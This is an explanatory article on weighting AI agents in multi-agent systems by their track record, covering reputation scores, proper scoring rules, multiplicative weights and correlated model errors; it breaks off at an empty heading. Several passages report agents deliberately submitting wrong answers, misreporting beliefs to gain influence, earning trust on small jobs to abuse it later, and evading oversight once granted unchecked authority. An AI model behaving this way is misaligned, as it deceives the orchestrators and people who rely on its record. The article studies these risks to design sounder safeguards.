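# Weighting AI Agents by Their Track Record in Multi-Agent Systems

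## What it means to weight AI agents by their record

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks or answers questions with some independence. Developers now run agents in groups. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), for example, describes a team of 1,000 that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Any such group needs a way to decide which agents' answers count, which agent gets the next task and which agents may act without a check. One way is to weight agents by their track record. The system records each agent's scores on past tasks and gives more weight, meaning a larger share of influence, work or authority, to agents that have scored well.

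An orchestrator is the program or model that assigns tasks to agents and uses what they return. For example, it might send ten agents the problem of finding the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Seven return (3, −1) and three return (3, 1). The orchestrator does not have the correct answer, but it has a score between 0 and 1 for each agent from earlier tasks. With one vote per agent, (3, −1) wins by seven to three. If each vote is instead weighted by the agent's score, and the three agents in the minority score 0.9 each while the other seven score 0.35 each, (3, 1) wins by 2.7 to 2.45.

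The problem comes from *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), though the scores here are only illustrative. In the paper, (3, 1) is wrong, and the three agents with the best records submitted it on purpose. If the error had instead been an algebra mistake shared by the seven weaker agents, adding up the scores in the same way would have selected the right answer.

### From a graded task to a weight

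Weighting by record runs as a loop. The orchestrator sets a task, an agent returns a result, and a person or program grades it. The grade changes the agent's stored score, which sets its weight on the next task. Zhang and colleagues update the records only after the group's answer is final, so a grade can affect only later answers.

Grades can come from many sources, such as a test suite for code or the eventual outcome for a forecast. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes a ledger that records whether the agent finished, what resources it used, whether it kept to its deadline and constraints, and how good the client thought the result was. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combines quality and lateness into one performance figure.

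When nobody knows the right answer, a system may score agents by whether they agree with the group. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) sets out a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, in which an agent's score rises when its vote matches the final decision and drops when it does not. Such a score measures accuracy only as far as the group is accurate.

There are also several ways to turn a score into a weight. One rule, used in the circle example, makes each agent's weight proportional to its score. Johnson adds a minimum weight, so that every agent keeps some influence, and a maximum, so that none dominates. Zhang and colleagues limit the combined weight of each clone group, a set of agents that run on the same underlying model and so tend to make the same errors. The multiplicative weights method uses no separate score and reduces an agent's weight directly when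 it errs.

### Three decisions that a record can drive

The ten agents working on the circle problem form an ensemble because they answer the same question and the orchestrator combines their answers into one. An agent's weight in an ensemble is its share of the vote.

A system can also use agents' records to choose which one gets the next job. Usually the chosen agent works alone, and an agent's weight is its chance of being selected. In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, a higher reputation score makes an agent more likely to receive a task. *DART* (2026), a framework for assigning work among language-model agents, tracks each agent's reputation, skills and current workload, since a reliable agent is of little use if it has a full queue or the wrong expertise.

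The same decision arises on an agent marketplace, a platform where human or AI buyers choose among agents offered by different owners. A buyer has no history with most sellers and depends on a reputation system, a set of rules that turns feedback on past behaviour into a public score. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents one called Cairn. Agents query it before they use a data source, tool or service, and afterwards submit a rating backed by evidence.

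Finally, a record can decide how much an agent may do unchecked. Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority", in which agents with little trust work under caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while those with high reputations face minimal intervention. A good enough score would earn an agent standing permissions for routine, reversible work. In healthcare or critical infrastructure, even a high-scoring agent would get access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, only after a human approves. Some designs use one record for several of these purposes. Johnson's protocol, for example, uses the same score to determine an agent's voting weight and its right to review or dispute other agents' contributions.

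A misjudged score does the most damage when it exempts an agent from checks. In an ensemble, the other agents can still outvote one that carries too much weight. When a job goes to the wrong agent, the result is often visibly poor, and the orchestrator can reject it and reassign the work, losing some time and a fee. Neither safeguard applies to an unchecked agent, and some of its actions are hard or impossible to reverse. Tomašev and colleagues give the examples of a financial trade, a deleted database and an email to an outsider.

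The loop also breaks if nobody grades the agent's work any more, because the agent then keeps the high score that earned it the freedom, however it performs afterwards.

### The Beta reputation score

The simplest record is a tally of good and bad results. The plain share of good results misleads when the tally is short, because an agent that has done one task and passed would have a perfect score. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, offered a remedy for online commerce that designers now apply to AI agents:

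score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The formula adds one good and one bad result to every agent's record, so an agent with no history scores 0.5, and one success in one task raises the score to 0.67. The two added results matter less as real results come in. Nine good results out of ten give 10/12, or 0.83, while ninety out of a hundred give 91/102, or 0.89, although the plain share is 0.9 in both cases.

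The added numbers follow from assuming that an agent succeeds at a fixed but unknown rate and that, before any evidence, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *r* good and *s* bad results, Bayes' rule gives a beta distribution for that rate with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1, whose mean is the score.

The distribution also shows how uncertain the estimate is, which the mean does not. An agent with one good result out of two and an agent with 100 out of 200 both score 0.5, but the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.22 for the first and 0.04 for the second. An orchestrator that uses only the score treats an unknown agent the same as one with a long, mediocre record. Johnson therefore also counts interactions, and keeps each new agent at the minimum weight until it has had enough interactions.

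A result can count as partly good and partly bad, so a half-satisfactory job can add 0.5 to each side of the tally. Jøsang and Ismail also let feedback on high-value transactions add more than feedback on small ones, which keeps a run of small transactions from dominating the score.

### The Brier score and honest probabilities

A tally of successes and failures ignores how sure the agent was. The Brier score accounts for this by taking the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose an agent submits a software patch and gives it a 0.9 chance of passing the tests. If the patch passes, the agent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and if it fails, (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every time.

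The score began in weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing scores tempted forecasters into "playing the system" by predicting whatever would score well instead of what they expected. Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the range of the form above. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, use the newer form to score people in forecasting tournaments.

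An example shows why the Brier score removes the incentive to misreport. An agent believes its patch has a 0.7 chance of passing. The table gives the agent's expected score for each probability it might report, both under the Brier score and under a simpler rule, the absolute gap between report and outcome. Lower is better under both rules.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute gap |
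|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The honest row, for instance, comes from 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Under the Brier score any move away from 0.7 makes the expected result worse. Under the absolute gap the agent does best by claiming certainty that it does not have. For an honest estimate *p* and a report *q*, the expected Brier score is

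(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The agent controls only the first term, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise.

A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the general theory. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score penalises an agent by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, another forecasting platform, uses the logarithmic score.

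The second term in the formula, *p*(1 − *p*), depends only on the question. An honest, well-informed agent should expect a score of about 0.05 on events with a 95% chance and 0.25 on coin flips. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same set of situations. An orchestrator that sends different work to different agents rarely has such a set. Karvetski and colleagues adjust for difficulty by comparing each forecast with the median of recent forecasts on the same question, which shows how much better the forecaster did than the crowd.

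### Forgetting old results

The Beta score gives a result from last year the same weight as one from this morning. That is reasonable if the agent never changes, but owners of AI agents replace the underlying model or rewrite the agent's instructions, and the old results then describe a different system. Many reputation systems therefore use a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1. Before adding each new result, the system multiplies the stored counts of good and bad results by this factor. A factor of 1 keeps every result at full weight, and a factor of 0 keeps only the latest result.

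ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, give an example of an agent that succeeds five times in a row and then fails once. After the five successes, the agent scores 0.86 if all outcomes count equally, but 0.75 with a forgetting factor of 0.5, because the early successes have lost most of their weight. After the failure, the score drops to 0.75 without forgetting and to about 0.5 with it.

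This quick response makes the score less certain. With a factor of 0.9, the discounted results can never add up to more than ten results' worth of evidence, however long the history. The score therefore cannot rise above 11/12, or about 0.92, and an agent with a thousand straight successes scores almost the same as one with fifty. A low factor also makes the score fluctuate more with ordinary bad luck.

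Forgetting old results also makes scoring more lenient. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* uses a smoothed score that lets an agent recover from past errors. This is welcome if the agent's owner has fixed the fault, but less so if the agent is just waiting for a bad episode to fade. The right forgetting factor depends on how often agents change, and ElSalamouny and colleagues found no sound basis in the literature of the time for choosing one. They also note that discounting the past is a mistake if behaviour is constant.

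Some systems discount an agent's record by elapsed time instead of by number of tasks. Johnson shrinks both sides of an idle agent's tally, including the starting values, at the same rate. The agent's score stays the same, but it rests on less and less evidence until the agent works again.

### Four views and five questions

People disagree about whether to weight agents by their record, and there are four main views. One view is that agents with better records should get more weight, because past scores are the best available guide to the next task. Another is that all agents should count equally, because uneven weights add error and make the agents with more weight a target for attackers. A third is that each piece of work should be checked on its merits, with little attention to who produced it. The last is that agents or their owners should put up a stake, meaning money or collateral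 that they lose if the claim or work proves bad, so that those who know how reliable they are have a reason to reveal it.

The disagreement between them comes down to five questions:

- **Do past scores predict the next task?** A record in algebra may tell an orchestrator little about an agent's legal drafting.
- **Can agents raise their scores by choosing easy questions?** If they can, the record reflects what they chose to attempt as well as how good they are.
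- **Do agents report honestly when influence is the prize?** A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for an agent that wants a good expected score, but an agent that wants to outrank its rivals has a different aim.
- **Can colluding agents and fake identities capture the weights?** One party may run many false identities, known as Sybil identities, or several agents may vouch for each other.
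- **Does good behaviour last when betrayal pays?** An agent can earn trust on a long run of small jobs and abuse it on a large one.

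## The case for weighting agents by their record

The main argument for weighting by record is that some agents are right much more often than others, and an orchestrator usually cannot tell which ones from a single answer. A record of past scores helps it find the better agents and give them more influence and work. A further argument is that records improve behaviour. If past results affect who gets future jobs, agents and the people who own and train them have a reason to take care.

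### Multiplicative weights

The strongest theoretical support comes from the multiplicative weights method, also known as Hedge. All agents start with equal weights. After each task the orchestrator gives every agent a loss between 0, the best result, and 1, the worst. It then multiplies each agent's weight by

exp(−rate × loss)

and divides all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1. The rate is a positive number that determines how sharply a loss cuts an agent's weight.

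Suppose three agents forecast whether each of three software patches will pass its tests. The loss is the Brier score, and the rate is 1.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Forecast for patch 1, which passes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Loss | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| New weight | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Forecast for patch 2, which fails | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
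| Loss | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| New weight | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Forecast for patch 3, which passes | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Loss | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| New weight | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

After patch 1, for instance, the orchestrator multiplies C's weight by exp(−0.64), or 0.53, and A's by 0.99, before rescaling. C does best on patch 3, but its weight recovers only a little because it depends on C's total loss over all three tasks.

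If the orchestrator follows one agent per task, chosen at random in proportion to the weights, its expected loss over the three tasks is 0.72. Agent A, the best single agent, would have lost 0.30 alone. The difference, 0.42, is the method's regret. More than half of it comes from patch 1, when there was no record yet. With equal weights throughout, the expected loss would have been 0.75.

There is an upper limit to the regret, and the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows how to find one by following the sum of the weights before rescaling. With *N* agents that each start at 1, the sum starts at *N*. Each task multiplies it by at most exp(−rate × group's loss + rate²/8), so a group that has lost a lot is left with a small sum. But the sum cannot fall below the best agent's own weight, which is exp(−rate × best agent's total loss). Putting the two facts together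 and taking logarithms gives, after *T* tasks,

regret ≤ (ln *N*) / rate + rate × *T* / 8

A low rate makes the orchestrator slow to find the best agent, which increases the (ln *N*) / rate term. A high rate makes it overreact to single results, which increases the other. The best compromise is a rate of √(8 ln *N* / *T*), and the limit is then

regret ≤ √(*T* ln *N* / 2)

*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this result to Freund and Schapire, who devised Hedge. With 10 agents and 1,000 tasks, the rate is 0.14 and the regret is at most about 34 units of loss, or 0.034 per task. With 10,000 tasks, the limit rises to 107 units but falls to 0.011 per task. Increasing the number of agents from 10 to 100 over 1,000 tasks raises the limit only from 34 to 48. In *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, Gravin,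 Peres and Sivan (2016) proved that no better analysis could lower the limit for this method, and showed that varying the rate over time can reduce the worst case by at most a third.

The guarantee holds even if an opponent who knows the weights chooses the losses to do as much damage as possible. It therefore does not depend on agents making independent errors, on their skill staying constant, or even on past scores predicting future ones.

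However, a group that stays close to its best single agent may still fail 40% of its tasks if that agent does. If one agent is best for the first 500 tasks and another for the last 500, the guarantee compares the group only with whichever did better overall. The guarantee also does not ensure that the weighted group beats an equal vote, and forecasters have often found simple averages hard to beat. Its practical value depends on what a unit of loss stands for, since 34 deleted databases are far worse than 34 failed tests. Finally, losses depend on the answers agents choose to give, and under multiplicative weights an agent can sometimes gain influence by misreporting its beliefs.

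### When only the chosen agent is graded

Multiplicative weights needs a loss for every agent on every task. An ensemble provides this, because all its agents attempt the same task. When an orchestrator sends each task to a single agent, it gets a loss only for that agent. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who chooses among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and sees only what the chosen machine pays.

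An orchestrator that always picks the agent with the highest score can get stuck. One unlucky failure may put the best agent behind, and without new jobs it has no chance to recover. The orchestrator therefore has to try other agents from time to time. A common rule, called upper confidence bound or UCB, adds a bonus to each agent's score that shrinks as the agent does more jobs:

score + √(2 ln(all jobs so far) / this agent's jobs)

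Suppose one agent has done 80 of 100 jobs and scores 0.8, and another has done the other 20 and scores 0.7. Their exploration bonuses are 0.34 and 0.68, so the less tested agent gets the next job with a total of 1.38 against 1.14.

Another solution keeps multiplicative weights but divides the chosen agent's loss by its chance of selection. A loss of 0.5 from an agent with a one-in-ten chance counts as 5, to make up for the tasks on which the orchestrator did not choose it. The estimates are right on average but noisy. The limit on regret grows with √(*NT* ln *N*) instead of √(*T* ln *N*), which makes large groups much harder to learn about. Going from 10 agents to 100 multiplies the limit by about 4.5, compared with 1.4 when every agent is graded on every task.

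*DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a UCB rule into a system of language-model agents. A core agent picks a few task agents, which propose solutions and grade one another's work. Grades from agents with higher reputations count for more. An agent's reputation rises if its combined grade reaches a threshold and falls otherwise. The core agent then chooses the next task agents based on their reputation, price and UCB exploration bonus.

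In the tests, every agent ran on the model DeepSeek-R1, and prompts told some to act with high ability and others with medium or low ability. With three agents chosen from 18, DRF solved 92.9% of a set of Python programming problems. DyLAN, which also selects agents through mutual ratings, solved 88.3%, and Reflexion, in which agents revise their work after criticism, solved 86.5%. On logic puzzles, with five agents chosen from 18, DRF scored 70.5% and DyLAN 66.2%. DRF's average costs were lower in both cases.

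These systems differ in much more than their use of reputation, and Lou and colleagues did not test DRF with its reputation scores switched off. The prompts also created large, fixed gaps in ability, which are the easiest kind to detect from a record. As printed, DRF's penalty formula subtracts less reputation from an agent with a worse grade, the opposite of what the text describes. DRF also exempts agents from further reputation checks once they score above 0.9, so an agent that later deteriorates could keep its high reputation.

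### Cooke's classical model

Building a record from ordinary work takes time. Roger Cooke's classical model, developed for human experts, creates one in advance by testing them. Governments and companies use the model where data cannot settle a question. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies that used the model from 2006 to 2015.

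Each expert answers between about 7 and 17 test questions from their own field. The experts do not know the answers, but the analysts do or soon will. For each quantity an expert typically gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The analysts then compute two scores:

- **Calibration** is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the expert's stated probabilities were correct. If seven of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, that probability is about 1 in 110,000.
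- **Information** measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a broad background distribution. Narrower ranges score higher.

Each expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration is below a cut-off, which the analysts choose to give the weighted group the best combined score on the test questions. In practice, calibration matters far more than information because it varies so much. Across the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. An overconfident expert therefore cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

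Equal weighting looks riskier. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate.

Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies on the questions used to set the weights, but this is weak evidence because the method fits the weights to those same questions. Researchers rarely learn the true answers to the questions that prompted a study, so they hold back some test questions, compute weights from the others, and check how well the group does on the ones held back.

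Researchers dispute the results of this exercise. Robert Clemen held back one question at a time in 14 earlier studies and found that performance weights did better in 9, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that holding back one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who did worst on it, and the group then predicts that question with those weights. They also point to large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and the published ones. Eggstaff and colleagues used every possible split of the questions and found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions.

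Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting won in 26 of 33 studies, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the methods were equally good. The methods were scored on the product of calibration and information. The performance-weighted groups were about twice as informative as the equally weighted groups, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. Given these results, someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights.

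Such a short test may also not be able to tell experts apart. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. A simulation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) suggests that the harm comes from relying too heavily on the test. With eight experts and 20 test questions, weights without an optimised cut-off reduced error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Optimising the cut-off put nearly all the weight on one or two experts, and most or all of the gain disappeared.

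Language models can answer thousands of test questions cheaply, so the shortage of test data is a smaller problem for them than for human experts. But the evidence from human experts does not apply directly to language models because, as *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* notes, it concerns estimates of quantities, not probabilities of events.

### Results with language-model agents

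Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's approach to language models. They used 20% of the questions in each subject as a test to set the models' weights, and the rest for evaluation. They scored the models with the logarithmic score instead of calibration times information, and made each model's weight proportional to the exponential of its average score. This is the multiplicative weights formula applied once, to the whole test.

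One panel had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4, three leading models of similar quality. The other added four models of varying strength. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and on MMLU-Pro, its harder successor.

| Panel and test | Majority vote | Equal averaging | Best single model | Weighted by record |
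|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 similar models, MMLU | 94.2 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| 3 similar models, MMLU-Pro | 87.0 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| 7 mixed models, MMLU | 92.3 | 92.1 | 93.5 | 94.3 |
| 7 mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 84.2 | 83.8 | 88.0 | 87.8 |

When the models are similar, the choice of weights hardly matters. In the mixed panel, the weaker models lower the accuracy of the equal-weight methods, and weighting by record prevents most of that loss. On MMLU-Pro, the weighted group does only about as well as the best single model, so if the best model is already known, an orchestrator can use it alone and save the cost of running the other six.

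Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested a record against agents that try to mislead the group. Each agent starts with a credibility score of, for example, 0.5. After each question, a judge model rates the group's answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The update is

new score = old score × (1 + rate × contribution × reward)

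An agent that contributed heavily to a bad answer loses the most. A coordinator model receives the scores when it combines the agents' answers. The agents never receive their contribution scores, which makes those scores harder to game.

The main tests used two honest agents and three prompted to insert subtle errors, all running on small open models. The baselines were a single agent, a coordinator without the scores, a majority vote, and a method that picks the answer most similar to the others. Credibility scoring usually raised accuracy by 5 to 25 percentage points over the coordinator without scores, though it lowered it by 7 points for one combination of model and task. In a simpler setup where agents did not communicate, the gain over uniform weights was 2 to 6 points.

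On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, a majority vote did better than credibility scoring, even with dishonest agents in the majority. The dishonest agents sometimes switched to the correct answer after discussion, and the judge made mistakes in dividing credit. The scores depend heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced the GPT-4o mini judge with a weaker model, the accuracy of their best group on GSM8K fell by 54%. They acknowledge that with a strong enough judge, it might be better to have the judge do the task itself.

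*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAPS, a system with no central judge in which agents declare what they can handle and receive matching messages. Each agent keeps its own Beta reputation score for every peer, with a forgetting factor, and avoids sending messages to peers with poor scores. It can also ask other agents about a peer. It counts reports from witnesses it trusts and reports that roughly agree with its own estimate, but at a discount.

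Li and colleagues compared RAPS with single agents, fixed team structures, automatically designed workflows and centrally controlled teams. RAPS scored highest on all five benchmarks. They also ran RAPS without the reputation scores to isolate the effect of reputation. On MMLU with five honest agents, reputation raised accuracy from 86.9% to 88.2%. With two honest agents and three adversarial ones, it raised accuracy from 33.3% to 83.0%, while none of the other systems exceeded 32%. Some of this gain comes from checking the work, because a model audits each message before the reputation score changes.

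Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern among the older methods they tested alongside their own. When all agents were honest, a plain majority vote beat every existing reputation system on competition mathematics and Python programming. When the system was under attack, the best existing methods were the Beta score for mathematics and EigenTrust, a reputation system from peer-to-peer networks, for programming. Records help most when agents differ widely in quality or some are hostile.

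### Topic-specific records and earned authority

An agent can be excellent at one kind of work and poor at another, and a single score hides this. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes "reliability tracking", which would keep separate records by topic. An AI system would collect a public figure's or organisation's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then check each statement against primary sources or later events and produce a rating for each type. A user might learn that someone is reliable on one topic but overpromises on another. Forethought argues that a general reputation mixes too many qualities together and is easier to game.

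The proposal concerns pundits, politicians and companies, but Zheng and Zhang's results support the same idea for AI agents. Their mixed panel scored 94.3% on MMLU and 87.8% on MMLU-Pro with separate weights for each subject, compared with 93.3% and 87.0% with one weight per model. However, dividing a record by topic leaves fewer results in each part.

Tomašev and colleagues also want to replace the single score. They distinguish reputation, an agent's public history, from trust, a threshold that each client sets for a particular job. In their proposal, an agent would carry a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a specific skill. A client who needs a legal document translated could look for an agent with a legal translation credential from a respected AI consortium. The client would then depend on the issuer's judgement, so issuers would need good records too.

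The same framework includes the graduated authority described earlier, in which agents with better reputations work with less oversight. Part of the case for this is that checks cost money. Suppose a check costs $5 and catches every failure, and a failure would cost $100. Checking pays if the agent fails one time in ten, since the expected damage is $10 per job, but not if it fails one time in fifty, since the expected damage is then $2. If a failure would cost $10,000, skipping the check makes sense only for an agent that fails less than once in 2,000 jobs, and a record of a few hundred jobs cannot establish that. This is a good reason to limit unchecked work to low-stakes, reversible tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues do.

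They also propose ways to take authority back. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour, the system would immediately cancel its permissions and any it had passed on to other agents. An agent that delegates part of a job could pass on only the permissions needed for that part. The design has not yet been turned into a working system.

### Records as an incentive

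Even a record that predicts poorly could be useful if it makes agents more careful. On a marketplace without records, an owner who pays for a better model or more testing gets little in return, because buyers cannot distinguish that agent from a careless one. With records, the owner can recover the cost through later jobs. Tomašev and colleagues describe reputation as a valuable asset because damage to it reduces an agent's future earnings. Forethought makes a similar point about pundits, who can now make bold, wrong predictions without consequences. The strength of the incentive depends on how much future work a good record brings.

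Experiments with AI agents give mixed support. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents learned through trial and reward how to rate one another and how to act on the ratings. They developed norms that promoted cooperation without predefined rules for reputation or extra rewards for cooperating. However, the agents were trained for this purpose in simple games.

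Language models responded less well to reputation in *CoopEval* (2026), which tested them in social dilemmas, games where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all do so. Reputation was significantly less effective than repeated play at producing cooperation. Giving the models more detailed information about a player's past slightly reduced cooperation. The models cooperated less with players that had cooperated in the previous round than with players that had no history. For now, the incentive argument is more convincing for owners and for agents trained with records than for a language model that is simply told it has a record.

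## The case for counting agents equally

An orchestrator that weights every agent equally doesn't need to grade them or store their scores. It takes a plain average of numerical estimates or a majority vote on answers. Decades of forecasting research have found the plain average hard to beat, even though it ignores differences in skill. One reason is that estimating weights introduces new errors. Another is that an agent's score doesn't show whether its mistakes differ from the others', which matters as much to an ensemble as how often each agent is right.

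### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists often have several forecasts of the same quantity and a long record of how far off each has been. In theory, they should give more weight to the forecasts with smaller errors. Clemen (1989) reviewed the literature in *Combining forecasts* and concluded that combining forecasts improves accuracy substantially, but that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Stock and Watson named this mismatch between theory and results the "forecast combination puzzle".

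Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable over time and across countries. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, responded least to recent performance. Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, similarly found that few weighting schemes beat the simple average for growth and unemployment in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, although the evidence for weighting was stronger for inflation.

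Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the result to errors in estimating the weights. Suppose two agents estimate the same quantity. Neither is biased, their errors are independent, and the variances of those errors are 1 and 1.44. If the first agent has weight *w*, the error variance of the combined estimate is

*w*² × 1 + (1 − *w*)² × 1.44

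The best weight for the first agent is 1.44 / 2.44, or 0.59, which gives a variance of 0.590. Equal weights give 0.610. Equal weighting therefore removes 39% of the better agent's error variance, and knowing the best weights exactly would remove only another 2%.

In practice the orchestrator has to estimate *w* from past results. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that if the estimate is independent of the new forecasts, it adds

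variance of the weight × variance of the difference between the two forecasts

The second factor here is 2.44, so a standard deviation of 0.09 in the estimated weight cancels the gain of 0.020. An orchestrator whose estimates are typically around 0.50 or 0.68 instead of 0.59 would do just as well with equal weights.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the orchestrator needs about 29 graded tasks per agent to break even. With 100 tasks it keeps about 70% of the gain. Breaking even is easy for an agent that does thousands of similar tasks, but hard if the agents keep changing. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, for example, the orchestrator never retains enough evidence to break even. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* also lists such changes as a cause of the problem, since weights that suited the old conditions may not suit the new ones.

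A compromise is to move halfway from equal weights to the estimated ones. In the example, this captures three-quarters of the possible gain and adds a quarter of the estimation noise.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues instead that the usual tests may miss real improvements from weighting, because variability in the underlying forecasts can hide even large differences caused by the weights. On this account, some studies that found no benefit were unable to detect one.

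### Shared errors

The two agents in the example made independent errors, which AI agents rarely do. Suppose *n* agents are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The error variance of their plain average, as a multiple of one agent's, is

*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*

Adding agents shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.8 have a variance of 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82, so they are worth about 1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.2 independent agents. The table lists the equivalent number of independent agents for other cases.

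| Error correlation | Worth of 10 agents | Worth of 100 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) derives these limits for human and other sources and calls them "remarkably low".

Agents that run on the same model share errors because they learned from the same data and have the same gaps and misconceptions. Different instructions and random variation in their output make their answers differ somewhat, but cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured shared errors in language models that judge which of two answers is better. Two judges built from the same model, differing only in the random seed used in training, had error correlations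 of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. An orchestrator that favours agents with the best records may therefore choose a group that tends to make the same mistakes.

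*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on judging whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

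Weighting the votes by accuracy raised the result only to 72.2%. The models' individual accuracies ranged from 64% to 72%, so their weights were nearly equal. But the equal vote did poorly on two other sets of sentences, where the best single model beat the full panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

The same happened in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. When errors overlap this much, a track record may be more useful for picking one agent than for weighting votes.

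### What individual records leave out

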